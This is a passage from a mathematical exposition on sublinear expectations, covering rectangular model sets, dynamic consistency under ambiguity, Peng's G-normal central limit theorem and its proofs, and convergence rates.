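The main consequence of rectangularity is the law of iterated upper expectations. Let Z depend on the whole sequence, and let V(x) be the largest value of E_Q[Z | X₁ = x] over the models Q in 𝒫 for which x is possible. The law states that

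Ê[Z] = Ê[V(X₁)].

One half, Ê[Z] ≤ Ê[V(X₁)], needs no assumption about the set 𝒫. For any P in 𝒫, the ordinary law of iterated expectations gives E_P[Z] = E_P[E_P[Z | X₁]], which is at most E_P[V(X₁)] because V(X₁) is the largest conditional expectation. Taking the supremum over P gives the inequality.

For the other half, fix any P in 𝒫 and a small ε > 0. For each x, choose a model Q_x whose conditional expectation of Z is at least V(x) − ε. Join the law of X₁ under P to these continuations. By rectangularity the resulting model R belongs to 𝒫, and

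Ê[Z] ≥ E_R[Z] ≥ E_P[V(X₁)] − ε.

Since P and ε were arbitrary, Ê[Z] ≥ Ê[V(X₁)]. The same argument works at later dates. (When X₁ has a continuous range, the choice of Q_x requires some care with measurability, and Chen and Epstein use an increasing sequence of models instead.)

For S₂³, V(2) = 32 and V(−2) = −14, which average to 9. The law therefore holds for the adaptive set but fails for the product set, where the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 9.

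### Consistent plans

The same law holds for lower expectations, and it prevents the reversals that troubled the maxmin decision maker in the previous section. Suppose a person will receive S₂³ units of utility. After the first step, they can swap this for a fixed amount slightly above its maxmin value at that point:

| First step | Maxmin value of S₂³ | Fixed amount offered |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 14 | 14.1 |
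| +1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| −1 | −13 | −12.9 |
| −2 | −32 | −31.9 |

The person will accept the swap whatever happens. Before the first step, the plan to swap has an expected value of (14.1 − 31.9)/2 = −8.9 if the first step has size 2 and −4.4 if it has size 1, so its maxmin value is −8.9. With the product set, keeping S₂³ is worth 0 at the start, so the person plans to keep it, knowing that they will want to swap after seeing one step. With the adaptive set, keeping S₂³ is worth −9 at the start, so they plan to swap and then do so.

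In general, suppose that one plan's conditional maxmin value is at least as high as another's after every possible first observation x. With a rectangular set, a plan's value at the start is the lower expectation of its conditional values, so the first plan is also at least as good at the start. Someone with such a set can therefore find their best plan by working backwards from the last decision, and they will have no reason to abandon it later.

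Epstein and Schneider also prove a converse. They apply the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms to the person's preferences after every history and add dynamic consistency, along with milder conditions on known lotteries and impossible events. A person satisfies these conditions exactly when they have a rectangular set of models, update each model by Bayes' rule and rank options by the maxmin rule with discounted utility. The theorem does not restrict beliefs about the next step. Any choice of next-step laws after each history generates exactly one rectangular set. These laws may vary with the history, so people can learn from what they observe.

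### "Independently and indistinguishably distributed"

If there is nothing to learn, the set ℒ of possible next-step laws is the same after every history. Epstein and Schneider (2003) study this case in a companion paper, *IID*, where the letters stand for "independently and indistinguishably distributed". Apart from a technical closure, their set of models contains every model whose next-step law belongs to ℒ after every history. When σ can be 1 or 2, this is the adaptive set.

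Epstein and Schneider's definition gives the same upper expectations as Peng's condition. If we start with their set, rectangularity gives the law of iterated upper expectations. Because ℒ doesn't depend on the past, the conditional upper expectation of φ(x, X_{i+1}) after the history x is the largest value of E_q[φ(x, X)] over q in ℒ, which equals the unconditional Ê[φ(x, X_{i+1})]. Substituting this into the law yields Peng's formula. If we start with Peng's condition instead, we can apply his formula repeatedly, from the last term back to the first. Each step uses only the upper expectation over ℒ, so the result equals the upper expectation over Epstein and Schneider's set. A maxmin decision maker therefore assigns the same value under either definition to any act that depends on finitely many trials.

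Peng's condition also restricts each individual model. Let X be the past, Y the next term, c = Ê[φ(Y)], and h any non-negative function of the past. For every P in the set,

E_P[h(X)(φ(Y) − c)] ≤ Ê[h(X)(φ(Y) − c)] = Ê[h(X)(Ê[φ(Y)] − c)] = 0.

Since this holds for every h, the conditional expectation of φ(Y) given the past is at most c under P. No model's next-step law can give φ(Y) an expected value above the upper bound set by ℒ. *Exponential Concentration Inequalities For Independent Random Vectors Under Sublinear Expectations* (2026) uses a conditional bound of this kind to apply classical martingale arguments to one model at a time.

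The word "indistinguishable" refers to a distinction that Epstein and Schneider take from Walley. Suppose someone is told the same few facts about each coin in a series, and that the coins are unrelated. They have no reason to treat the coins differently, but also no reason to think that the coins all have the same bias. A Bayesian who uses an i.i.d. prior is nevertheless certain that the frequency of heads will converge to a particular number. Even repeated tosses of one coin can raise this problem. Epstein and Seo (2010) describe a coin tossed by different people, whose technique affects the outcome in a way nobody understands.

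Epstein and Schneider propose a test of whether a person regards coins as indistinguishable without regarding them as identical. Consider a bet on heads followed by tails, a bet on tails followed by heads, and a half-and-half mixture of the two. If the prize is worth 10 and the probability of heads can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, the maxmin values are as follows.

| Bet | One-law set | Product set | Adaptive set |
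|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then tails | 2.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Tails, then heads | 2.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Half of each | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.67 |

Someone who thinks the coins are identical gains nothing from mixing. Someone with the adaptive set is indifferent between the two pure bets but strictly prefers the mixture, which is the pattern Epstein and Schneider look for. Someone with the product set has the same preferences, so the test can show that a person doubts whether the coins are identical, but not that their set is rectangular.

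### Other notions of independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler define independence using the product set and its mixtures, and Epstein and Schneider point out that Walley and Fine use essentially the same definition. Epstein and Schneider accept that this definition may suit trials that take place side by side, with no decisions in between. Their own definition, like Peng's, assumes that the trials come in an order.

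Marinacci instead defines independence through a capacity, a generalised probability that need not be additive. *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity* (2026) compares this approach with Peng's, which uses expectations. A product rule for events alone cannot distinguish the product set from the adaptive set in our example. In both sets, the upper probability that X₁ lies in A and X₂ lies in B is the product of the two separate upper probabilities, yet the upper expectation of S₂³ is 0 in the product set and 9 in the adaptive set.

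### Does the adaptive set contain too much?

For the coins, the adaptive set includes a model in which heads has probability 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. Few people believe that one toss of a coin affects the next, and "independent" seems an odd word for a set that contains such models.

The Ellsberg urn makes this objection, which Epstein and Schneider raise themselves, sharper. Suppose the urn from the previous section holds between 15 and 45 black balls, and a person will first learn whether the ball is yellow. For a prize of 10, "black or yellow" is worth 6.67 at the start and "red or yellow" is worth 5, so the person has the usual preference for "black or yellow". To make the set rectangular, we must combine every possible probability of yellow, from 1/6 to 1/2, with every possible probability of red given "not yellow", from 2/5 to 2/3. In the enlarged set, the probability of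 red ranges from 0.2 to 0.56, although the person knows that it is exactly 1/3. "Black or yellow" is now worth 4.44 and "red or yellow" is still worth 5, so the enlargement makes the person consistent but reverses the preference that the theory was meant to explain.

Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency can be problematic in some settings. They attribute the problem to choices that people cannot express through preferences about the next observation alone, such as the bet on "black or yellow". They argue that many models in economics and finance avoid this problem because the modeller starts from beliefs about the next step. One of their examples is a random walk in which the probability of an upward step is known only to lie between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2 for some κ between 0 and 1.

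They also distinguish the laws that a person considers possible from the set of laws that represents the person's preferences. The second set can be larger because it reflects backward induction as well as belief. This distinction answers the complaint about coins with memory if the set is only meant to describe choices. It is less helpful to a statistician who wants to report an upper probability as a statement about the coins.

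Chen and Epstein argue that ignorance of the law of each trial "logically implies (or at least suggests)" ignorance of how the trials are related. On this view, using the product set means being certain that the law of a trial never varies with earlier outcomes, so it is not a neutral choice.

Not knowing each variable's distribution seems to suggest, but does not imply, that we don't know how the variables depend on each other. Suppose ten coins of unknown bias lie in ten sealed boxes. We know nothing about each bias, but we have good reason to believe that the result in one box cannot affect the bias in another, so the product set describes this situation better. The reply is more convincing for the daily returns on a share, because traders respond to earlier returns and nobody knows exactly how.

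Someone who prefers the product set can still use results about the adaptive set. Because the adaptive set contains the product set, its upper expectations are upper bounds for those of the product set, and its lower expectations are lower bounds. These bounds can be loose, as for S₂³, but are exact for some quantities, including S₂².

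## What replaces the bell curve when the variance is uncertain?

In the adaptive set, each step has size 1 or 2, and an opponent may pick the size after seeing the earlier outcomes. Peng's central limit theorem shows that, for a large number of steps n, the details of such a set affect the sum only through the two ends of the variance interval. No single curve describes the limit, however, because the worst model depends on the test function.

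### Peng's theorem

Let X₁, X₂, … be i.i.d. in Peng's sense, with mean zero under every model, variance interval [σ̲², σ̄²] with σ̲ > 0, and a finite upper expectation of |X₁|³. Let φ be bounded and Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds some constant. Then, as Peng proved,

Ê[φ(W_n)] → u(1, 0),

where the function u(t, x) solves the G-heat equation

u_t = G(u_xx), u(0, x) = φ(x), with G(a) = ½(σ̄²a⁺ − σ̲²a⁻).

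Subscripts denote partial derivatives, a⁺ is max(a, 0) and a⁻ is max(−a, 0). The rule that assigns u(1, 0) to each φ is a sublinear expectation, called the G-normal distribution. If a random quantity ξ has this distribution, the limit is Ê[φ(ξ)], and more generally u(t, x) = Ê[φ(x + √t ξ)].

If σ̲ = σ̄ = σ, then G(a) = ½σ²a and the equation becomes the ordinary heat equation. Its solution at (1, 0) is the expected value of φ(σZ), so the classical theorem is a special case. *G-Expectation, G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus of Ito's type*, which introduced the G-normal distribution, credits this link between the heat equation and the normal law to Bachelier and Einstein.

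The theorem holds under a weaker condition than full independence. Peng's formula need only hold for functions that are quadratic in the new term, so other features of that term's distribution may depend on the past.

Peng and Zhou (2019), in *A hypothesis-testing perspective on the G-normal distribution theory*, restate the result in classical language. Let ε₁, ε₂, … be ordinary i.i.d. variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite third absolute moment. An experimenter picks each σ_i between σ̲ and σ̄ after seeing ε₁, …, ε_{i−1}, and the i-th term is X_i = σ_iε_i. The largest expected value of φ(W_n) over all rules for picking the σ_i converges to u(1, 0). This version also allows σ̲ = 0.

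### Which variance applies where

Suppose the rescaled sum stands at x with a fraction t of the steps still to come, and the opponent wants the final value of φ to be as large as possible on average. For large n, the best achievable average is close to u(t, x). With one extra step X to come first, it is close to the upper expectation of u(t, x + X/√n), which we can expand as

u(t, x) + u_x·X/√n + ½u_xx·X²/n.

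The middle term has mean zero under every model, so we can drop it. The upper expectation of the last term is ½σ̄²u_xx/n if u_xx is positive and ½σ̲²u_xx/n if it is negative, which equals G(u_xx)/n in both cases. The extra step adds 1/n to t, so u grows at the rate G(u_xx), as the equation requires. The next section turns this sketch into a proof.

The opponent therefore uses σ̄ where u is convex in x and σ̲ where u is concave, because spreading out the outcomes raises the average of a convex function and lowers the average of a concave one. Intermediate values of σ never help the opponent, so the limit is the same whether σ at each step must be either 1 or 2 or can be anything from 1 to 2.

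If φ is convex, the expected value of φ(x + σ̄√t Z) is convex in x for every t, so it solves the G-heat equation. As Fang and colleagues point out, the limit is then the expected value of φ under the normal law N(0, σ̄²). For a concave φ, it is the expected value under N(0, σ̲²). With σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, the upper expectation of |ξ| is 2√(2/π), or about 1.60, and the lower expectation is about 0.80. A risk-averse maxmin decision maker needs the upper expectation of a convex function, so for large n they value W_n as if it were normal with variance σ̄², regardless of σ̲.

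Most functions are convex in some places and concave in others. *A Note On G-normal Distributions* (2014) finds explicit answers for some of them by looking for solutions of the form a(t)φ(x). For σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, one such φ is a wave with period 2π:

- Between −π/3 and π/3 it equals cos(1.5x), which is positive and concave.
- Between π/3 and 5π/3 it equals −2cos(0.75(x − π)), which is negative and convex.

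The heights and slopes of the two pieces match where they meet. G(φ″) is ½φ″ on the first piece and 2φ″ on the second, and it equals −1.125φ on both. So u(t, x) = e^(−1.125t)φ(x), and the limit of Ê[φ(W_n)] is e^(−1.125), or about 0.325. Among normal laws with a constant σ between 1 and 2, σ = 1 gives the largest value, which is only 0.275.

Other functions usually require numerical computation. *Responsive Distribution of G-normal Random Variables* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree in which the process moves up by h, moves down by h or stays where it is in each short period Δt. The upward and downward moves each have probability ½σ²Δt/h². The calculation starts from φ at the final time and works backwards, setting σ to σ̄ wherever the second difference of the values is positive and to σ̲ wherever it is negative. A forward pass with these choices then gives the probability of each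 end point.

The forward pass produces an ordinary probability law under which the expected value of φ is approximately Ê[φ(ξ)]. Pei and colleagues call the limit of this law, as the grid becomes finer, the "responsive distribution" of φ. With a variance interval of [0.04, 1], they find that it is N(0, 1) for x² and N(0, 0.04) for −x². For sin 3x and x³, the volatility has to switch over time, and the resulting law is not normal. The G-normal distribution therefore has no single histogram, because the law depends on φ.

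### Solutions with kinks

The solution u does not always have the derivatives that appear in the equation. Suppose σ̲ = 0 and φ(x) = −|x|. The opponent wants the sum to end near zero, and the best strategy is to stop it where it is, so u(t, x) = −|x| for all t. This function has a kink at x = 0, so u_xx does not exist there.

Viscosity solutions deal with this by applying the equation to smooth functions that touch u. If a smooth function ψ equals u at some point with t > 0 and lies on or above u nearby, we require ψ_t ≤ G(ψ_xx) at that point. If ψ lies on or below u instead, we require ψ_t ≥ G(ψ_xx). A continuous function u that meets both requirements at every such point, and equals φ at t = 0, is a viscosity solution. For a smooth u, these conditions are equivalent to the equation. For example, if ψ touches u from above, then ψ_t = u_t and ψ_xx ≥ u_xx, and since G is increasing, ψ_t =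 G(u_xx) ≤ G(ψ_xx).

At the kink of −|x|, a smooth function touching from above has ψ_t = 0, and G(ψ_xx) ≥ 0 because σ̲ = 0, so the first requirement holds. The second holds automatically because no smooth function can touch this kink from below. Peng's construction relies on each continuous φ of at most polynomial growth having exactly one viscosity solution of that kind, which makes u(1, 0) well defined. If σ̲ > 0, kinks in φ disappear immediately. *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* (2007) notes that the viscosity solution is then a classical one.

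### A definition without an equation

Hu and Zhou (2012), in *Multi-dimensional central limit theorems and laws of large numbers under sublinear expectations*, define the G-normal distribution by a stability property: for all a, b ≥ 0,

aξ + bξ′ has the same distribution as √(a² + b²) ξ.

Here ξ′ is an independent copy of ξ, with the same distribution as ξ and Peng-independent of it. To see why a limit of W_n should have this property, split 2n terms into two blocks of n. Then W_{2n} = (W_n + W′_n)/√2, where W′_n is an independent copy of W_n. Letting n grow gives the property for a = b, and blocks of unequal length give the other cases.

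We can also recover the equation from the property. Peng independence gives Ê[ξ + ξ′] = 2Ê[ξ], while stability gives √2·Ê[ξ], so Ê[ξ] = 0. The same argument gives Ê[−ξ] = 0, so ξ has mean zero under every model. Now let u(t, x) = Ê[φ(x + √t ξ)]. Stability with a = √s and b = √t gives

u(s + t, x) = Ê[φ(x + √s ξ + √t ξ′)] = Ê[u(t, x + √s ξ)].

For small s, we can expand the right-hand side as before, with s in place of 1/n, and the G-heat equation follows with σ̄² = Ê[ξ²] and σ̲² = −Ê[−ξ²].

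Normal laws with an unknown but constant variance lack the stability property. Let η be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, and let η′ be an independent copy. η³ has mean zero under every model. For η + η′, the opponent can give η standard deviation 2, then give η′ variance 4 if η is positive and variance 1 if it is negative. The expected value of (η + η′)³ is then 3(4 − 1)E[η⁺], or about 7.2. If the limit were the worst normal law, this value would have to be 0.

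### The probability of a large sum

For the upper probability that ξ exceeds a threshold c ≥ 0, there is a simple formula:

(2σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲))·Φ(−c/σ̄),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The opponent achieves it by using σ̄ while the sum is below c and σ̲ once it is above. High volatility helps the sum reach the threshold, and low volatility helps keep it there.

To derive the formula, we treat the rescaled sum as a continuous path that starts at 0 and runs until time 1. The path must first reach c, and until then it is a Brownian motion with volatility σ̄. By the reflection principle, each path that reaches c and ends above it has an equally likely mirror image that ends below it. The probability of reaching c by time 1 is therefore 2Φ(−c/σ̄), twice the probability that a Brownian motion with constant volatility σ̄ ends above c.

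From then on the path has volatility σ̲ above c and σ̄ below it. Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2022), in *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits*, identify this process as an oscillating Brownian motion and give its density. When it starts at the threshold and runs for a time t, its distance from c is distributed as σ̲√t|Z| if it ends above c and as σ̄√t|Z| if it ends below. Let p be the probability that it ends above. The process has no drift, so the average distances on the two sides must balance:

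pσ̲ = (1 − p)σ̄, which gives p = σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲).

This doesn't depend on how much time is left when the path reaches c. Multiplying p by 2Φ(−c/σ̄) gives the formula.

It remains to show that no other rule does better. Consider the function

- u(t, x) = (2σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲))·Φ((x − c)/(σ̄√t)) for x ≤ c,
- u(t, x) = 1 − (2σ̲/(σ̄ + σ̲))·Φ((c − x)/(σ̲√t)) for x > c.

The function u is convex in x below c and concave above, and it solves the relevant heat equation on each side. At x = c the two pieces have the same value and slope, and both have u_xx = 0. So u solves the G-heat equation, and as t falls to 0 it approaches the indicator of x > c, except at c itself. Under any volatility rule, the expected rate of change of u along the path is ½σ²u_xx − G(u_xx), which is never positive. The probability of ending above c is therefore at most u(1, 0), the value in the formula.

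Peng and Zhou find the same solution by noting that u can depend on x and t only through (x − c)/√t, which reduces the problem to an ordinary differential equation. In *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, Peng, Yang and Yao (2018) credit the explicit solution to Jiang and Ye.

For c < 0, the second piece of u gives the upper probability of exceeding c as 1 − (2σ̲/(σ̄ + σ̲))·Φ(c/σ̲). By symmetry, the lower probability of exceeding c ≥ 0 is (2σ̲/(σ̄ + σ̲))·Φ(−c/σ̲). The table compares these bounds, for σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, with the range of probabilities under normal laws with constant variance.

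| Threshold c | Constant variance: lowest and highest | G-normal: lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 33.3% and 66.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% and 30.9% | 10.6% and 41.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% and 15.9% | 1.5% and 21.2% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% and 5.0% | 0.03% and 6.7% |

For every c ≥ 0, the upper probability is 2σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲) times the highest probability under any constant variance. This factor is 4/3 in the example and at most 2. It equals 2 when σ̲ = 0, because the opponent can then freeze the sum once it passes the threshold.

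The upper probability that ξ ≤ x, viewed as a function of x, looks like an ordinary distribution function. Peng and colleagues calculate its mean as √(2/π)(σ̲ − σ̄), which is about −0.80 in the example. No model in the set can have this distribution function, because ξ has mean zero under every model. To attain the upper probability, the opponent needs a different rule for each x.

The two-sided upper probability that |ξ| exceeds c has no closed form, but Peng and Zhou show that it is very close to twice the one-sided upper probability. It cannot be larger than that, because upper probabilities are subadditive, and for c > σ̄/2 it is smaller by at most (2(σ̄ − σ̲)/σ̄)·Φ(−2c/σ̄). At c = 3.92, where the worst constant variance gives 5%, doubling the one-sided value gives 6.67%, with an error of less than 0.005 percentage points. The error is small because a path that has come near one threshold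 will hardly ever reach the other, so a rule that varies the variance to reach either tail does almost as well on each as a rule that aims for that tail alone.

### From smooth functions to events

Peng's theorem covers Lipschitz functions, and he extends it to bounded, uniformly continuous ones by uniform approximation. The indicator of W_n > c jumps at c, so it needs another argument. For a small ε > 0, the indicator is at least the continuous function that rises linearly from 0 at c to 1 at c + ε, and at most the one that rises linearly from 0 at c − ε to 1 at c. The upper probability that W_n > c therefore lies between the upper expectations of these two functions.

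By the theorem, these converge to the corresponding upper expectations for ξ. The first limit is at least the upper probability that ξ > c + ε, and the second is at most the upper probability that ξ > c − ε. The tail formula is continuous in c, so both bounds approach the same number as ε shrinks. The upper probability that W_n > c therefore converges to the value in the formula.

The argument works for events whose boundary has negligible upper probability under the limit. Peng and Zhou remark that φ can be any Borel-measurable indicator, but this is too broad even for ordinary coin tosses. If each X_i is ±1 with equal chances, W_n always lies in the countable set of numbers k/√m, with k and m whole numbers, and the normal distribution gives this set probability zero.

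### Skewness from symmetric steps

Each step in the example is symmetric given the past, but ξ³ and −ξ³ both have a positive upper expectation. Suppose the opponent uses σ = 2 for the first half of the steps, then keeps σ = 2 if the sum so far is positive and switches to σ = 1 if it is negative. By the calculation for η + η′, the expected cube is about 7.2/2^(3/2) = 2.54 in the limit, which is a lower bound for the upper expectation of ξ³. Hu (2009) uses this argument for all odd powers in *Explicit solutions of G-heat equation with a class of initial conditions*. Reflecting x to −x leaves the G-heat equation unchanged, so −ξ has the same distribution as ξ, and the upper expectation of −ξ³ equals that of ξ³.

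Hu also finds the exact value. By scaling, u(t, x) = t^(3/2)P(x/√t) for some function P, so the G-heat equation again reduces to an ordinary differential equation. For σ̲ = 1 and σ̄ = 2, solving Hu's equations numerically gives an upper expectation of about 4.0. The opponent should use σ = 2 when the sum is above −0.78√t and σ = 1 when it is below, where t is the fraction of steps left. The boundary is negative because a sum slightly below zero can still become positive, so high volatility can still raise the expectation.

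The cube is neither bounded nor Lipschitz, but Hu and Zhou cite an extension of the theorem to continuous functions of polynomial growth. Convergence is already visible in very short sums. The previous section found an upper expectation of 9 for S₂³, and the same backward calculation gives 18 for S₃³ and 29.25 for S₄³. Dividing by n^(3/2) gives upper expectations of 3.18, 3.46 and 3.66 for W_n³.

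### If the variances cannot react

The previous section described two smaller sets for the same steps. In the one-law set, σ is unknown but the same at every step, so W_n converges to N(0, 1) or N(0, 4). The upper expectation of φ(W_n) converges to the larger of the expected values of φ under these two distributions.

In the product set, each model fixes a list of sizes in advance. Lindeberg's version of the classical theorem then implies that W_n is close to normal, with variance equal to the average of the σ_i². This average can be close to any number from 1 to 4, so the limit is the largest expected value of φ(σZ) over all σ from 1 to 2. *Semi-G-normal* (2021) calls the corresponding distribution semi-G-normal and describes it as intermediate between the classical normal and the G-normal.

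The two small sets can have different limits. The probability that σZ lies between 1 and 2 is 13.6% for σ = 1 and 15.0% for σ = 2, but it reaches 16.1% for σ = 1.47. The limit of the upper probability is therefore 15.0% for the one-law set and 16.1% for the product set, whose models can mix sizes to reach that average variance. For the functions used so far, the two sets agree:

| Limit of the upper expectation of | One-law set | Product set | Adaptive set |
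|---|---|---|---|
| W_n² | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| indicator of W_n > 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| indicator of W_n > 3.29 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| the wave φ(W_n) | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| W_n³ | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Hu proves that the G-normal upper expectation is never below the supremum over constant variances, and for the cube it is strictly above. The two are equal for convex and concave functions, so anyone using only these functions need not decide whether variances can react to earlier outcomes. For other functions the decision matters, though for one-sided tails with c ≥ 0 the G-normal value is at most twice the product-set value.

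### Several dimensions

If each term is a vector X with d components, the variance interval becomes a set Θ of covariance matrices. Hu and Zhou define, for every symmetric d × d matrix A,

G(A) = ½Ê[⟨AX, X⟩] = ½ sup { tr(AQ) : Q in Θ },

where ⟨AX, X⟩ is the quadratic form of A at X, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Θ is bounded, closed and convex. The limit of Ê[φ(W_n)] is again u(1, 0), where u now solves u_t = G(D²u) with initial value φ, and D²u is the matrix of second derivatives. For d = 1 this is the earlier G. Their theorem requires mean zero under every model and a common bound on the upper third moments. The terms need not be identically distributed, as long as the average distance between their individual covariance sets and Θ tends to zero.

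For example, suppose that two components each have variance 1 and that their correlation ρ can be anything from −½ to ½, possibly changing from step to step. If a₁₁ and a₂₂ are the diagonal entries of A and a₁₂ is the off-diagonal one, then tr(AQ) = a₁₁ + a₂₂ + 2ρa₁₂, so

G(A) = ½(a₁₁ + a₂₂ + |a₁₂|).

The opponent chooses ρ = ½ where the mixed derivative of u is positive and ρ = −½ where it is negative. In the limit, each component on its own is an ordinary standard normal variable. But their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ per step, so it is G-normal with variance interval [1, 3].

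## Why does the theorem hold, and how fast is the convergence?

The sketch in the previous section covered only one extra step and ignored the error terms. A proof must show that the sum of n such errors tends to zero as n grows. The speed at which it does so determines how large n must be for Ê[φ(W_n)] to be close to its limit.

### Peng's proof

Let φ be bounded and Lipschitz, and suppose for now that σ̲ > 0. Peng follows the solution u of the G-heat equation along the partial sums. After i steps, a fraction 1 − i/n of the steps is still to come, so define

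U_i = u(1 − i/n, S_i/√n).

The sequence U_0, …, U_n starts at the claimed limit, U_0 = u(1, 0), and ends at U_n = φ(W_n), so we need to show that Ê[U_n] − U_0 tends to zero.

The difference U_n − U_0 is the sum of the n changes U_{i+1} − U_i. In each change, the remaining time falls by 1/n and the position moves by X_{i+1}/√n. A Taylor expansion, to first order in time and second order in space, gives U_{i+1} − U_i = J_i + R_i, where R_i is a remainder and

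J_i = u_x·X_{i+1}/√n + (½u_xx·X_{i+1}² − u_t)/n.

The derivatives are evaluated at (1 − i/n, S_i/√n), so they depend only on the first i outcomes. Once these outcomes are fixed, the u_x term drops out as in the sketch, and the rest has upper expectation (G(u_xx) − u_t)/n. The upper expectation of J_i is therefore zero whatever the first i outcomes are. Peng independence then lets us drop the terms of the sum J_0 + … + J_{n−1} one at a time, starting with the last, without changing its upper expectation, so the whole sum has upper expectation zero.

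Under a single model, the J_i usually do not average to zero. If the opponent uses σ̲ where u is convex, or σ̄ where u is concave, the conditional mean of J_i is −½(σ̄² − σ̲²)|u_xx|/n. Apart from the remainders, U_i stays constant on average when the opponent plays optimally and falls on average by ½(σ̄² − σ̲²)|u_xx|/n at each step where the opponent chooses the wrong volatility.

By subadditivity, Ê[U_n] differs from U_0 by at most the upper expectation of |R_0| + … + |R_{n−1}|. The remainders arise because u_t and u_xx change slightly during a step. Suppose that u_xx is Hölder continuous with some exponent γ between 0 and 1, which means that

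|u_xx(t, x) − u_xx(t, y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ,

and that similar bounds hold for u_t and for changes in time. A step of length |X|/√n then changes u_xx by at most C|X|^γ·n^(−γ/2), and multiplying by X²/n gives a remainder of order n^(−1−γ/2). The n remainders together are of order n^(−γ/2), provided that |X|^(2+γ) has a finite upper expectation.

Peng takes the Hölder bound, the deep part of the proof, from Nikolai Krylov's theory of fully nonlinear parabolic equations. It is an interior estimate, so it holds only away from t = 0, where u still has any kinks of φ. Peng therefore adds a little extra time h and follows u(1 + h − i/n, S_i/√n), so that the remaining time never falls below h. This changes the starting and final values by at most a constant times √h. Letting n → ∞ and then h → 0 proves the theorem. The argument gives no rate, because C grows as h shrinks and Peng does not track how fast.

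The proof uses σ̲ > 0 only in this estimate. When σ̲ is positive, G increases with slope at least ½σ̲² everywhere, so the equation smooths every kink. When σ̲ = 0, kinks can last, like the one in −|x| in the previous section.

To cover σ̲ = 0, Peng adds a little ordinary noise, replacing each X_i by X_i + εη_i, where the η_i are independent standard normal variables. This changes G(a) to G(a) + ½ε²a, so the lower variance is at least ε² and the first part of the proof applies. The total noise in the normalised sum is ε times a standard normal variable for every n. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, the noise changes the upper expectation by at most Lε, both for the sum and for the limit. Since this bound does not depend on n, we can let ε shrink to zero at the end.

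### Compactness instead of estimates

*Tightness, weak compactness of nonlinear expectations and application to CLT* (Peng, 2010) gives a second proof that avoids the Hölder estimate. Ê[W_n²] = σ̄² for every n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the upper probability that |W_n| > K is at most σ̄²/K². One bounded interval therefore contains nearly all the probability for every n and every model, a property called tightness. Tightness implies that along some subsequence, the upper expectation of φ(W_n) converges for every bounded continuous φ.

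Peng then has to show that all such subsequences have the same limit. He splits each sum into two halves, then into quarters, and so on, choosing further subsequences as he goes. This produces limit variables ξ_t for fractions t of the steps. Their increments are Peng-independent, and the distribution of each increment depends only on the length of its time interval. The function u(t, x) = Ê[φ(x + ξ_t)] then satisfies u(t + s, x) = Ê[u(t, x + ξ_s)], which leads to the G-heat equation as in the previous section. Since that equation has only one viscosity solution, every subsequence has the same limit and the whole sequence converges. The case σ̲ = 0 needs no separate treatment. But compactness doesn't determine how large n must be, so this proof gives no rate either.

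Blessing and Kupper (2022), in *Nonlinear semigroups and limit theorems for convex expectations*, treat the sum as an operator applied n times. For a function f, let I(t)f be the function whose value at x is Ê[f(x + √t X)]. By Peng independence, applying I(1/n) to φ n times gives a function whose value at 0 is Ê[φ(W_n)]. Let S(t) be the corresponding operator with the G-normal ξ in place of X. By the stability property, applying S(s) and then S(t) is the same as applying S(s + t). The operators I(t) generally lack this property. For example, the sum of two independent coin tosses does not have the distribution of a single rescaled toss. But for smooth f, both (I(t)f − f)/t and (S(t)f − f)/t tend to G(f″) as t falls to zero.

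Under suitable conditions this agreement is enough, a principle called Chernoff approximation. In its simplest case, (1 + a/n)^n tends to e^a because 1 + at and e^(at) have the same derivative at t = 0. Blessing and Kupper prove a version for nonlinear operators, again by compactness, but identify the limit through a comparison principle for semigroups instead of viscosity solutions. They require only that Ê[(X² − c)⁺] tends to zero as c grows, which is weaker than the finite moment of some order above 2 needed in Peng's 2010 proof.

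Finite variances are not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose that for every positive whole number k, the set of models allows a step that equals k or −k with probability 1/(2k²) each, and 0 otherwise. Every such step has variance 1, but if the opponent uses k = n for all n steps, the sum stays at 0 with probability at least 1 − 1/n, so the limit is not standard normal.

### Rates that allow σ̲ = 0

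We can get a rate without relying on the equation to smooth φ by smoothing u ourselves. Krylov does this using stochastic control in *On Shige Peng's central limit theorem* (2018). He writes the limit as the largest expected value of φ at the end of a Brownian path whose volatility a controller may vary within [σ̲, σ̄]. For Lipschitz φ, the resulting function u(t, x) is Lipschitz in x and changes by at most a constant times √s over a time s, but it may not be differentiable everywhere.

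Krylov averages u over a small window, of width ε in space and ε² in time. The averaged function u^ε is smooth and lies within a constant times ε of u, but its third derivative in x can be as large as a constant times ε^(−2). The controller is permitted to hold σ constant for a time s, so u(t + s, x) is at least the expected value of u(t, x + σ√s Z). The same inequality holds for every shifted copy of u, and therefore for their average u^ε. Letting s tend to zero gives (u^ε)_t ≥ G((u^ε)_xx).

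We can now follow u^ε along the partial sums as in Peng's first proof. The main terms have upper expectation at most zero. The Taylor remainders are of order ε^(−2)·n^(−3/2) per step, or ε^(−2)·n^(−1/2) in total. Smoothing adds an error of order ε, so choosing ε = n^(−1/6) makes both errors of order n^(−1/6). This bounds Ê[φ(W_n)] from above. For the lower bound, Krylov swaps the roles of the two problems by smoothing the value function of the n-step sum and following it along the controlled Brownian path.

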